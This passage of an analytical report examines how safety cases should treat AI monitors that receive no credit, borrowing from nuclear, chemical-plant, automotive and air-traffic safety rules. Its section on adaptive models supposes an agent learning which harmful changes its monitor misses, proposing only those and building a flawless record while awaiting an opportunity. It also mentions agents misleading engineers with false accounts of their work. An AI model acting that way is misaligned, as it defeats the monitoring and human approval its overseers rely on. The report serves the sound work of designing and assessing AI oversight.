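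The model can also be extended to cover the monitor. If half of the credited safeguards' failures share a cause with the monitor's failures and the rest are independent, a monitor that otherwise fails on one demand in ten stops only about 45% of what gets past the credited safeguards, which is just short of breaking even.

An analyst who uses this model needs a value for β. The NRC looks for groups of components that might fail from one cause because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It has warned that analysts who are unsure how to form these groups can overestimate common-cause failures. Nuclear analysts can consult decades of failure records. An AI monitor and a credited safeguard might fail together because they share an underlying model, a prompt or a misleading transcript, but AI developers have no comparable record of how often this happens.

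The company could plant harmful changes, collect those that get past the credited safeguards, and count how many the monitor also misses. If the credited safeguards miss one change in 100, a thousand planted changes would leave about ten for testing the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a different kind of safeguard probably makes a system significantly safer, but that it is very hard to show by how much. That is a good reason to run a monitor while being careful about how much credit it gets.

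### Importance measures and what they leave out

Nuclear analysts use importance measures to rank the components in a risk model. Risk achievement worth is the risk when a component is assumed to have failed, divided by the normal risk. Davis, Denning and Saltos helped define it for the NRC, to identify the features whose reliability matters most for keeping risk at its present level. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of total risk that comes from combinations of failures that include the component. More exactly, PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure* defines it as the probability that at least one such combination occurs, divided by the probability of the accident.

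Human approval scores highly on both measures in the company's original risk model. If engineers accepted every change, the access restrictions would be the only barrier, and harmful events would rise from 0.1 to 1 a year, so the risk achievement worth is 10. The Fussell-Vesely value is 1 because every harmful event in the model requires the engineers to fail.

To calculate the same measures for the monitor, the company must add it to the model. Suppose the monitor stops 80% of what gets past the credited safeguards. The total risk is 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.005 = 0.041 harmful events a year. If the monitor caught nothing, the risk would rise to 0.185, so its risk achievement worth is 0.185 / 0.041, or about 4.5. Combinations that include a missed detection account for 0.036 of the 0.041, so the Fussell-Vesely value is about 0.88.

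Uninstalling the monitor would raise the risk less than an unnoticed failure would. The risk would return to 0.1, about 2.4 times its level with a working monitor. The risk achievement worth is higher because engineers would keep trusting the failed monitor, which would also keep interrupting jobs. The relevant figure depends on whether the company would know that the monitor had stopped working.

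The safety case's own risk model, however, omits the monitor. No combination of failures includes it, so its Fussell-Vesely value would be 0. Assuming that it had failed would not change the calculated risk, so its risk achievement worth would be 1. A component with no effect on risk would have the same values, but the monitor has them only because the model omits it. A model that included the monitor only as a barrier would still miss the harm from false stops, which needs its own entry.

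Regulators apply numerical cut-offs to these measures, but the cut-offs can only sort components that are in the model. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a 2000 letter from the NRC's advisers, adds that different measures give different insights and that an expert panel makes the final classification. The panel could notice that a monitor was missing from the model if its members knew about the monitor.

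Omissions like this can be more dangerous than faulty components. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that did not deal properly with some hazard. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that hazard was a fault in a single sensor.

### If the main claim is wrong

The calculations so far treat *p* as known. In practice, a company has an argument that *p* is no more than 0.01, and the argument may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that pessimistic inputs do not solve this problem, because the flaw may be in the reasoning that connects the inputs to the conclusion.

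Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include that doubt. An assessor states only the beliefs that they can defend, and the method finds the worst result consistent with those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, start with an expert who has confidence 1 − *x* that a safeguard's probability of failure on demand is no more than *y*, and who will say nothing else about it. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly *y* if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The average is

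*y*\* = (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *x* × *y*.

If the company is 90% confident that *p* is no more than 0.01, the bound on *p* is 0.109. With ten demands a year, the company can rule out only an expected rate above 1.09 harmful events a year, although its main claim implies a rate of at most 0.1. The 10% doubt accounts for 0.1 of the 0.109, so even if the company were 90% confident that *p* is no more than 0.001, the bound would fall only to about 0.101. To justify a bound of 0.001 from prior belief alone, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that *p* is no more than 0.0001.

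AI developers are unlikely to have that much confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies two methods of combining confidence to part of an argument that an AI model cannot carry out serious cyber attacks. One multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim. The other adds up the doubts, which left no confidence at all with the example figures. If a conclusion rests on five claims and needs 95% confidence, each claim needs about 99%. According to the paper, that level is extremely difficult to reach for any claim in that part of the argument.

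Bloomfield and Rushby used both methods in earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use, because the methods give very low figures for almost any large argument. They still consider them suitable where every step must succeed, such as when a developer must detect a new kind of cyber attack and then take the dangerous AI function out of service within a week. A claim that depends on a monitor's alarm also requires every step to succeed. If the monitor flags 90% of runaway jobs, an engineer answers 90% of those flags in time and the pause command works 90% of the time, the company stops only about 73% of runaway jobs.

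Successful operation reduces the effect of doubt fairly quickly. A safeguard that usually fails is very unlikely to handle 50 demands in a row, so 50 successes nearly rule out very high failure probabilities. For an expert with 90% confidence in a failure probability of one in 2,000 (0.0005), Bishop and colleagues calculate that the worst-case figure falls from about 0.1 to 0.0013 after 50 successes and to 0.00054 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.0005, however long the record, unless the expert states a further belief, such as some chance that the software has no faults.

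After ten successes, which would take the company one year at ten demands a year, the worst-case figure would fall from 0.109 to about 0.014. But the method works only if the demands are representative of later use and somebody recognises every failure. A monitor can undermine both conditions. If it pauses the most obviously harmful changes before an engineer sees them, the record covers only the remaining changes. If the company relies on the monitor to discover failures, it may count a loss that the monitor missed as a success.

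Calling the results "conservative" can also overstate what they guarantee. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that the results can be only as conservative as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow. If the company is wrong to have 90% confidence in its main claim, the method won't correct the error. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the method uses worst-case beliefs because they are consistent with what the assessor knew beforehand, and the assessor need not hold them.

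### Why a superfluous claim can help

Strigini (2025) argues in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that regulators are right to like seeing a weaker claim alongside the main one in a safety analysis. For example, an analysis may claim that an accident has a probability of one in ten million, and also show that, even if this were wrong, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The regulators' preference looks irrational because the weaker claim would be superfluous if the main one were certainly true.

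His reason is that the weaker claim limits the probability of an accident if the main claim fails. Suppose a regulator has 90% confidence in the main claim. With no backup, the worst-case probability of an accident is about one in 10. A backup claim of one in 10,000, if the regulator is sure of it, reduces this to about one in 100,000, even though the backup claim is a thousand times weaker than the main one.

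The company in the running example could use the same approach. Suppose it can show that, even if its main claim is false, no more than one harmful change in ten will take effect. The worst-case figure becomes

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019,

or 0.19 harmful events a year instead of 1.09. If the company has only 99% confidence that at least one of the two claims is true, it has to add the remaining 1% at a failure probability of 1:

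0.9 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.028.

The remaining 1% of doubt now accounts for more than a third of the total, so the company has to be very sure of its backup claim, though the claim itself can be modest.

An AI monitor is an obvious source for such a claim. The company might argue that the monitor would still stop nine in ten harmful changes if human approval turned out to be much worse than expected. Evidence for this has to come from cases where approval has broken down. If an agent's false account of its work misled both the engineers and the monitor, the backup would fail along with the main claim. The company would also have to account for the monitor's extra demands and harmful interventions. Using the monitor this way would give it some credit in the safety case, even if only a little. If the company left the monitor out of the safety case but it still reassured a regulator,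 the decision would still depend on the monitor.

The benefit of a backup claim is temporary because successful operation gradually rules out the worst cases by itself, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) explain in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. In the company's example, the worst-case figure after ten successes is about 0.014 with or without the backup claim, so the claim is useful for roughly a year. But a major update to the agent brings back the doubt by making the old record less relevant. A backup claim may therefore keep helping a company that updates its agents every few months.

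Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also recommend studying how often past safety claims proved wrong, and by how much, to find realistic figures for the doubt. Aviation has a long history to study, but AI developers have published risk reports for only a few years. In one known error, Anthropic's February report relied on weapons classifiers that had not been running on contractors' conversations. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the doubt should not be zero.

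### When a capable model adapts

All these methods work best when the pattern of demands is stable. Unlike a relief valve, a capable AI model might learn which actions its monitor misses, either during training or by trying things and seeing what gets blocked.

Suppose the monitor always misses one kind of harmful change, which makes up a tenth of all harmful changes. The credited safeguards let through one in ten changes of this kind and stop all other harmful changes. In tests on a representative mix, the monitor detects 90% of harmful changes and the credited safeguards fail on one demand in 100. If an agent learns to propose only the kind that the monitor misses, the monitor stops nothing and the credited safeguards fail on one demand in ten. At ten demands a year, harmful events then rise from 0.1 to one a year.

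Even the Fréchet bounds would not have covered this. The company's upper limit of one joint failure in 100 was correct for the original mix of demands, but the agent changed the mix, which changed each safeguard's failure rate. The beta factor and the importance measures would be out of date for the same reason. The Bayesian calculation is in some ways more vulnerable, because its favourable results come from a record of success, and a model could build up a flawless record while waiting for a good opportunity.

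To allow for adaptation, the company could base the bound on the worst kind of harmful change that its testers can find, instead of the average. Then *p′* would be at least 0.1, and with two extra demands and the same *h*, *R* would be about 1.2 harmful events a year, much higher than 0.185. Even this is a bound only if the testers are at least as good as the model at finding weaknesses.

How much weight to give this worst case depends on how well the model knows the monitor's weaknesses. Mythos Preview, for example, failed to guess them. A company could make these weaknesses harder for the model to learn by changing the monitor often, but each change might also alter how engineers use the monitor, and the company would then have to measure *p′* again.

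## What do established safety rules require of uncredited functions?

Few companies could collect data for every input in those calculations. Engineers in hazardous industries face the same problem, so their standards supply default assumptions, such as the lowest failure rate anyone may claim without extra evidence. The standards also specify when an uncredited function still needs testing, usually because its failure could start an accident or disable a credited safeguard.

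These rules show how regulators and engineers have handled functions like the monitor in the running example. None of them binds the company in that example, whose agents could destroy customer records but not release toxic gas.

### How process plants award credit

Many chemical plants use layer of protection analysis. For one accident scenario, the analyst estimates how often the initial cause occurs and multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each credited safeguard. Suppose a level controller fails once in ten years, an operator responding to an alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown system fails one time in 100. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

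Analysts call a safeguard that earns credit an independent protection layer. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, such a layer must at least be effective, independent and auditable. Other safeguards may stay on the plant, but analysts don't include them in the multiplication. For example, if the alarm used the same sensor as the failed controller, the analyst would leave it out, and the calculated frequency would rise to one in 1,000 a year.

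GE's plant software documentation, *Safeguards and IPLs*, applies similar tests to a low-level alarm on a vessel and credits the alarm together with an operator's response. The alarm is independent of the controller whose failure starts the scenario because it has its own process connections and hardware. Staff can inspect it routinely, it is available at least 90% of the time, and it measures the liquid level itself.

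The monitor in the running example would probably not qualify as a protection layer. It failed on 20 of 100 planted demands, and a protection layer should normally fail on no more than 10 in 100. A better version might still qualify only in some scenarios. Primatech notes that the same safeguard can be a protection layer for one hazard and not for another. Similarly, Anthropic's weapons classifiers get full credit against known weapons and none against new kinds.

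Human approval could lose credit under the same tests. In a presentation, Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE, 2016) warned that an operator's independence is hard to demonstrate because operators both run the process and reduce its risks. It gave the example of an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor. An engineer who looks for the monitor's flag before approving a change depends on the monitor in the same way, so the two could not count as separate layers.

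Layer of protection analysis places few requirements on a safeguard that receives no credit. But if the safeguard's failure could start an accident, the analyst has to include that failure as the initial cause of a separate scenario.

### Limits on an ordinary control system

A chemical plant's closest equivalent to an uncredited AI monitor is its basic process control system, which keeps temperatures, pressures and levels where they should be. Companies usually don't build this system to safety standards, but it still prevents many accidents. It can also cause accidents when it fails.

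IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's functional safety standard for process plants, lets a plant claim that the control system reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, which means a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. To claim more, the plant has to design and manage the control system to the full standard. Otherwise, it can count only one protection layer in the control system if the control system started the accident sequence, and two if something else did. Marszal discusses these clauses together with common-cause failure in the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, since a control system that has just failed is a poor choice for stopping the consequences.

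The standard also bars analysts from assuming a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour for a control system that does not conform to the standard (clause 8.2.2). This limit, added to the cap on credit for the control system's help, keeps the plant from understating how much harm the system could cause.

IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, has the same limit. It also sets conditions for a company that wants to treat a control system as not safety-related even though its failures place demands on safety systems. The company must:

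- support the dangerous failure rate it claims with operating experience from a similar application, a recognised form of reliability analysis or an industry database;
- claim a rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour;
- identify every reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure mode and allow for it in the overall safety requirements;
- keep the control system separate from, and independent of, the safety systems and other measures that reduce the risk.

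If the company can't meet these conditions, it has to treat the control system as safety-related. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level, and a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour is the upper boundary of the lowest level for functions that run continuously. A company that claimed a lower rate would be claiming the performance of a safety system for a control system that it hadn't built as one.

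A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour comes to about 0.088 over a year of continuous running, or one every 11 years. The earlier worked example assumed that the monitor's interventions directly caused harm only once every 200 years (*h* = 0.005). If every dangerous failure of the monitor caused harm, *h* would be 0.088 instead. The total for a monitor that prevents nothing would then rise from 0.185 to 0.268 harmful events a year. To break even, the monitor would have to stop 93% of harmful changes, up from 47%.

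The company could still justify a lower *h* by restricting the monitor's powers, because the limit applies to how often the monitor fails, not to what a failure can do.

Independence is the hardest condition for an AI monitor to meet. For access restrictions, the company might meet it by running the permission checker on separate servers. For human approval, it would also have to show that engineers reject harmful changes just as reliably when the monitor has not marked them. In the earlier example, engineers missed 21% of unmarked harmful changes but only 1% of marked ones.

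### Four categories of nuclear equipment

American nuclear plants traditionally sorted their equipment into two groups. Safety-related equipment is, roughly, what a plant relies on to keep the coolant in, shut the reactor down and limit the release of radiation during the accidents it is designed to withstand. The NRC imposed "special treatment" on it, meaning requirements that give extra assurance it will work. The requirements for all other equipment were much lighter. Risk assessments later showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affected the risk of an accident, while some of the other equipment affected it substantially.

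The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) introduced a voluntary alternative for plants, 10 CFR 50.69, which adds a second distinction.

| | Significant to safety | Of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| **Not safety-related** | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

RISC stands for "risk-informed safety class". An uncredited monitor would fall into the bottom row. It would be RISC-2 if losing or degrading its function could have a "significant adverse effect on defense-in-depth, safety margin, or risk", and RISC-4 otherwise. The quotation is from the current text of the rule, eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*.

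For RISC-2 equipment, the plant must check that its maintenance, testing and other treatment support the performance it assumed when it chose the category. It must then monitor the equipment's performance and adjust the treatment or the category if the assumption stops being true. It must also report any event that prevented, or would have prevented, the equipment from performing a safety-significant function. NRC inspectors verify that plants do this monitoring.

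The rule doesn't specify tests for RISC-2 equipment, so the amount of evidence needed depends on how well the equipment is assumed to perform. In the earlier calculation, the company assumed that its monitor would stop 80% of the harmful changes that get past the credited safeguards. Under a similar rule, it would need to support the 80% figure with tests on those changes and keep checking that it holds. If the company assumed only 50%, a smaller test might be enough.

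The waivers apply to the two categories of low significance, RISC-3 and RISC-4. For equipment in these categories, a plant can drop the NRC's full quality assurance programme, formal qualification for harsh environments, certain inspections and tests, most of the maintenance rule, and the usual event reports. The plant must still ensure with "reasonable confidence" that RISC-3 equipment can do its job in a design-basis accident, so it has to inspect and test the equipment periodically and correct faults promptly. The rule does not require this for RISC-4 equipment.

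To get these waivers, a plant's operator must categorise whole systems, not just the components whose requirements are expensive to meet. A panel with expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering makes the decision. The operator must also show that any increase in the risk of core damage or a large early release of radiation would be small.

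A low category isn't permanent either. The plant must review changes to its equipment, working practices and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, or usually every three or four years. AI companies change their agents far more often than nuclear plants change their equipment, so they would need more frequent reviews.

### The cut-offs, and what they catch

The rule itself gives no numbers for "significant". The usual numbers come from guidance by NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American nuclear industry. Under its document NEI 00-04, a component becomes a candidate for the significant categories if it exceeds any one of three limits:

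- a Fussell-Vesely value above 0.005, so that failures involving the component account for more than 0.5% of the risk;
- a risk achievement worth above 2, so that the risk would more than double if the component failed;
- a risk achievement worth above 20 for a common-cause failure of the component and others like it.

One of NEI's examples is a valve with a risk achievement worth of 1.7, which is below the limit. But if it and two similar valves all failed to open, the risk would be 54 times as high, so all three become candidates. The valve also exceeds the Fussell-Vesely limit, with a total of about 0.011 across its different ways of failing.

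The guidance also covers equipment that could start an accident. A component is a candidate, whatever it does afterwards, if it can directly cause an event that shuts down the reactor, impairs a key safety function and accounts for more than 0.5% of the risk. The analyst must then identify which of the component's features could cause the event. This test would cover a false stop by an AI monitor.

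NEI also counts indirect credit, treating a system as part of the risk model if another system in the model needs it or if it appears only implicitly through operators' actions. An analyst following this definition would have to include a monitor even if the model lists only the action it prompts, such as "engineer stops runaway job".

A component that falls below all three limits still needs further checks. The analyst recalculates the risk with human error probabilities at the high and low ends of their plausible ranges, does the same for common-cause failures, and assumes that no equipment is out of service for maintenance. These calculations can reveal a component that seemed unimportant only because the model used optimistic assumptions about something else. The plant also has to consider fires, earthquakes and periods when the reactor is shut down, and the panel reviews the result.

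The monitor in the worked example would easily exceed the limits, with a risk achievement worth of about 4.5 and a Fussell-Vesely value of about 0.88. Its own interventions, through the extra demands and the direct harm, account for 0.011 of the 0.041 harmful events a year, or about 27%.

But AI companies should not copy the numerical limits. A nuclear plant has thousands of components, so one that accounts for 0.5% of the risk stands out. In a system with two credited safeguards and a monitor, almost any component would exceed 0.5%. A Fussell-Vesely value is also only a share of the total risk, so a component can have a high value even when the total risk is negligible. An AI company that used the method would need to choose its own limits and state the total risk alongside them.

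American nuclear rules are moving further in this direction. In March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a new voluntary framework for commercial reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, writes that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central to safety classification, where older rules mostly used it as a complement. In July the NRC also proposed an optional quality assurance scheme that would grade requirements by safety and risk significance. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the Commission aimed to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. As classification depends more on the risk model, it matters more whether that model includes the uncredited functions.

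### Passive reactors and backup shutdown equipment

Some newer reactors, such as the AP1000, can use gravity and natural circulation to cool themselves after an accident. Their safety cases credit these passive systems, so the pumps and diesel generators that older plants depend on are no longer safety-related. Operators would still normally use the pumps and generators first.

In the mid-1990s, the NRC developed a policy called the regulatory treatment of non-safety systems. The designer begins with a "focused" risk assessment, which leaves out the help standby non-safety systems would give after an accident starts but keeps all the events that could start one. The result must meet the NRC's goals of less than one core damage accident in 10,000 years of operation and less than one large release in a million years. If it does not, the designer adds back to the assessment the non-safety systems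 needed to meet the goals, and those systems are then subject to requirements.

This is close to the removal analysis described earlier and is cautious in the same way, because it removes the system's benefits but not its potential for harm. The designer must also check whether a non-safety system lowers the estimated number of initiating events. In the running example, this check would identify a monitor whose pauses reduce the number of harmful changes that reach the engineers.

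Other triggers don't depend on the risk total. A system also carries requirements if the plant needs it to meet certain NRC rules for accidents beyond the design basis, to stay safe after an earthquake or beyond 72 hours after an accident, to protect the containment building in a severe accident, or to prevent harmful interactions between active systems and the passive safety systems. The designer sets reliability and availability goals for these systems. The more important ones also get explicit controls on how long they can be out of service, but they don't have to become safety-related.

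The NRC's Generic Letter 85-06, from 1985, shows how light such requirements can be. It covers backup equipment for when a reactor should shut down automatically but its control rods do not go in. A federal rule requires plants to have this equipment and make it reliable, but the equipment doesn't have to be safety-related.

The letter gives a lighter version of each part of the NRC's full quality assurance programme. The ordinary line organisation can verify compliance, so the plant needs no separate quality department for this equipment. But the plant still has to control design changes, test the equipment before use and periodically afterwards, evaluate the results, and correct what goes wrong. For the company in the running example, this might mean that the team that builds the monitor also tests it, keeps the results and follows up failures.

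### Assuming that the monitor works only when it does harm

British nuclear regulators classify a system mainly by what it does. *Safety systems* (2024), guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, defines a safety system as one that acts in response to a fault to protect against a radiological consequence. The definition implies no standard of reliability. A safety-related system does not have this protective duty but can still affect safety, often because its failure could place a demand on a safety system.

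An alarm is part of the control system if it sounds while a measurement is within its expected range and an operator responds by adjusting the plant. It is a safety system if it sounds because the measurement has left that range and the operator takes the necessary safety action. By analogy, a monitor that suggests a tidier way to write a database query would be an ordinary control, and one that alerts an engineer to an agent exceeding its instructions would be a safety system, even if the safety case did not credit it.

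European nuclear regulators have agreed a simpler rule for analysing design basis accidents, which ONR includes in its guidance. Analysts can credit a system only if it has a suitable safety class. They must assume that unclassified systems operate "only if they aggravate the effect of the initiating event".

The European rule is stricter than the worst-case formula in the last section. The formula assumes that the monitor prevents nothing, but it uses an estimate of how often the monitor does harm. Under the European rule, the analyst wouldn't use that estimate. If pausing a database job at the worst moment would make the accident worse, the analyst would assume that the monitor pauses the job then, and check whether the credited safeguards could still handle the accident.

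ONR also requires analysts to ignore every system that helps to prevent harm when they estimate how often faults occur. This keeps a monitor from gaining credit unnoticed in that estimate. In ONR's example of a worker entering a radioactive cell, the correct starting event is an attempt to enter. Counting only the entries in which a radiation monitor had already failed to detect the danger would be wrong, because it would already credit the monitor with detecting the danger in other cases.

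The company in the running example would make the same mistake if it counted only the ten harmful changes that reached an engineer, because it would be crediting the monitor with stopping the other 30. Under ONR's approach, the company would count all 40 as demands and list the monitor as a safeguard, so it would need evidence of the monitor's reliability. ONR tells inspectors to treat a feature as a safeguard whenever they are unsure whether it is a safeguard or a background condition, since the calculated risk is the same either way if the feature is independent.

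The rules strictly limit the credit a plant can claim for a safeguard. If the safeguard isn't independent of the fault it protects against, it gets no credit unless the plant shows that the connection can't stop it working. If it shares components with a system that has no safety role, the plant should normally claim a probability of failure on demand no lower than about 0.1. ONR interprets that limit as 0.3 for safeguards that use complex technology, such as an AI monitor, unless the plant has a robust justification for a lower figure. The company measured a failure probability of 0.2 for its monitor, but a nuclear inspector would probably not accept that figure on the basis of 100 planted jobs.

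ONR also reminds inspectors that safety systems can create new hazards, especially by operating at the wrong time or in unexpected ways, so inspectors have to consider more than failure to act on demand. According to the guidance, self-testing software is useful if it can't interfere with the function it checks, but if both run on the same processor, the safety analysis has to cover the self-tests too. ONR cautions against assuming that the benefit of self-tests outweighs the complexity they add.

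### Freedom from interference

Car makers run safety functions and ordinary software on the same computers, so they need rules to stop a fault in the entertainment software, for example, from affecting the brakes. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. Software with no graded requirements needs only ordinary quality management.

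If graded and ungraded software run together, the developer must either develop all of it to the highest grade involved or show freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one element can't spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement.

The standard describes three ways that software can interfere with other software. It can take processing time the other software needs or block it from running, overwrite its memory, or disrupt messages, for example by losing, delaying, repeating or corrupting them. In the earlier example, the busy monitor that slowed permission checks interfered with timing. A developer could prevent this by reserving processor time for the permission checker, and could test the protection by overloading the monitor.

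Freedom from interference is weaker than independence. It rules out failures that spread from one element to another, while independence in ISO 26262 also rules out failures with a common cause. In an earlier example, the monitor and the summary-writing tool shared a model. They could be free from interference if they ran on separate servers, but they would not be independent. Freedom from interference usually matters more for an uncredited monitor, because the safety case doesn't rely on the monitor to work when another safeguard fails.

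Neither property covers an engineer who checks less carefully because a monitor is running, since the engineer's behavior changes while the software works as designed. Car makers handle some problems like this under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, including foreseeable misuse by drivers.

### Rules written for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. Level A covers AI used in the safety system during operation, and level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop the system. Both levels are subdivided by whether the AI can make automated decisions. At level C, the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because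 the designer has sufficiently separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

Of all the categories in these documents, this is the one where an uncredited AI monitor fits most clearly. The monitor in the running example would be at level C, because its false stops lead to risky repairs and so to more demands on human approval. If the company credited the monitor with blocking harmful jobs, it would move to level A. To put it at level D, the company would have to do more than leave it out of the safety case. It would have to show that the monitor couldn't affect the safeguards at all, which is unlikely for anything that can pause a job.

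The classification deals with electronic safety functions, so it doesn't readily capture a monitor's influence on an engineer's judgement. It also comes from a technical report, which gives guidance but imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC intend the report's successor to be a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "safety component" as one that performs a safety function for a product or AI system, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The second criterion doesn't depend on what a developer claims for the component, so an uncredited monitor could meet it.

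Meeting the definition isn't enough to bring in the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on machinery or lifts. It can also count if it is intended as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, which includes critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example, and excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. The company's monitor would probably meet neither condition unless the company's agents worked on infrastructure of this kind.

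The limits are greater for developers of general-purpose models. The high-risk categories apply to AI systems with particular intended uses, and a model doesn't become high-risk just because somebody could use it in a dangerous setting. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents. These duties cover the provider's measures as a whole and don't classify each monitor. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, although developers such as OpenAI rely on monitors most heavily during training.

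### The rules compared

No published standard appears to deal specifically with AI monitors that a safety case does not credit. A developer setting requirements for such a monitor has to borrow from the rules below, most of which were written for equipment whose behavior changes little from month to month.

| Rule | What triggers a requirement | What it requires | What it waives or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
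| Layer of protection analysis | A claim of credit, or a failure that could start an accident | Credited layers must be effective, independent and auditable; failures that start accidents enter as causes | Little for safeguards that do neither |
| IEC 61511, ordinary control systems | A claim of credit, or a failure that places a demand on a protection layer | Risk reduction of no more than ten; assumed dangerous failure rate of at least 10⁻⁵ an hour | Design to the full standard, if claims stay within the limits |
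| IEC 61508, ordinary control systems | Failures that place demands on safety systems | Data for the failure rate, the same 10⁻⁵ limit, analysis of dangerous failures, and independence | Safety-related status, if the company meets every condition |
| 10 CFR 50.69, RISC-2 | Significant effect on safety despite not being safety-related | Treatment that supports the assumed performance, monitoring, adjustment and event reports | The full quality assurance programme for safety-related equipment |
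| Treatment of non-safety systems in passive reactors | Need for the system to meet risk goals or certain NRC rules, or to prevent harmful interactions | Reliability and availability goals, with explicit controls for the more important systems | Safety-related status |
| Generic Letter 85-06 | Backup shutdown equipment that a federal rule requires | Control of changes, testing, evaluation of results and correction of faults | A separate quality organisation and the full programme |
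| ONR guidance and the European rule | A role in responding to faults, or the potential to make them worse | No credit without a suitable safety class; analysis of unwanted operation | Proof that an unclassified system works when needed |
| ISO 26262 | Ungraded software that shares a system with graded software | Freedom from interference, or development to the highest grade | Development to a safety grade, if the software can't interfere |
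| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI within a safety function, or with an indirect effect on one | Guidance only, which depends on the usage level and the kind of AI | Specific functional safety requirements for AI with no effect on a safety function |
| EU AI Act | Intended use as a safety component in a listed product or in critical infrastructure | Risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight | Component-by-component classification for general-purpose models |

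## Should uncredited monitors meet the same standards as credited safeguards?

Aviation has already debated this question about conflict alerts for air traffic controllers, like the one at Überlingen. A conflict alert is a safety net, a function that only warns people of a danger that normal control should have prevented. In 2003 a commission of EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, adopted a policy that air traffic management had to meet its safety minima without relying on safety nets. The policy still set specific safety objectives for the nets, because they can create hazards of their own. An air traffic provider that installed a conflict alert therefore had to assess it but could not count its benefit towards the minima.

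### Brooker's case for counting the alerts

Peter Brooker of Cranfield University criticized the policy a year later, in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk Assessment is Wrong* (2004). Air traffic management has a target level of safety, which is the highest accident rate that planners will accept. Brooker argued that this target applies to the whole system. If conflict alerts prevent some deaths from mid-air collisions, a calculation that leaves out the alerts gives the wrong accident rate to compare with the target.

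Planners had also left out pilots' ability to see and avoid other aircraft. According to Brooker, they did so because it was unreliable, not because they excluded last-minute defences on principle. By that reasoning, a conflict alert that works well enough should count.

Brooker also thought the policy would tend to hold back safety improvements. A provider with a limited budget gets no closer to its target by improving an alert that doesn't count, so it has a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

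If alerts count towards safety, a provider with a good alert system might neglect the basic service. To prevent this, Brooker set separate targets for the total system and the basic service. For example, with invented figures, the total system may have at most one collision in 100 years and the basic service alone at most one in 20.

| | Basic service alone | Share of collisions the alert prevents | Total system | 2003 policy | Total target only | Two targets |
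|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | One in 50 years | 60% | One in 125 years | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Provider B | One in 10 years | 92% | One in 125 years | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The two providers are equally safe while their alerts work, but if the alerts failed, provider B would have five times as many collisions as provider A. The target for the basic service limits how many collisions such a failure can cause, much as a backup claim does in a safety case.

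The basic service is hard to measure once the alert is running. Controllers who have worked with an alert for years may handle traffic differently from controllers who never had one, so their record doesn't show how they would perform without it. Brooker's scheme requires a figure for how safe the service is without its safety nets, but the 2003 policy required one too.

### What replaced the policy

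EUROCONTROL later replaced the 2003 policy with one that gives safety nets some credit, under conditions. The new policy, set out in *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010), allows a safety net to be one of several mitigations for a hazard, but never the only one. A provider that uses a net this way should explain the net's role, show that it doesn't rely on the net too much, work out what happens if the net fails, and get formal acceptance from its regulator.

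The commentary is stricter than the policy. It advises that safety nets "should not be mitigation means" at all, and that the system should remain tolerably safe without them. One way to reconcile the two is to treat a net only as an extra aid to the controller's awareness, but a provider could reasonably be unsure how much credit the net could then receive.

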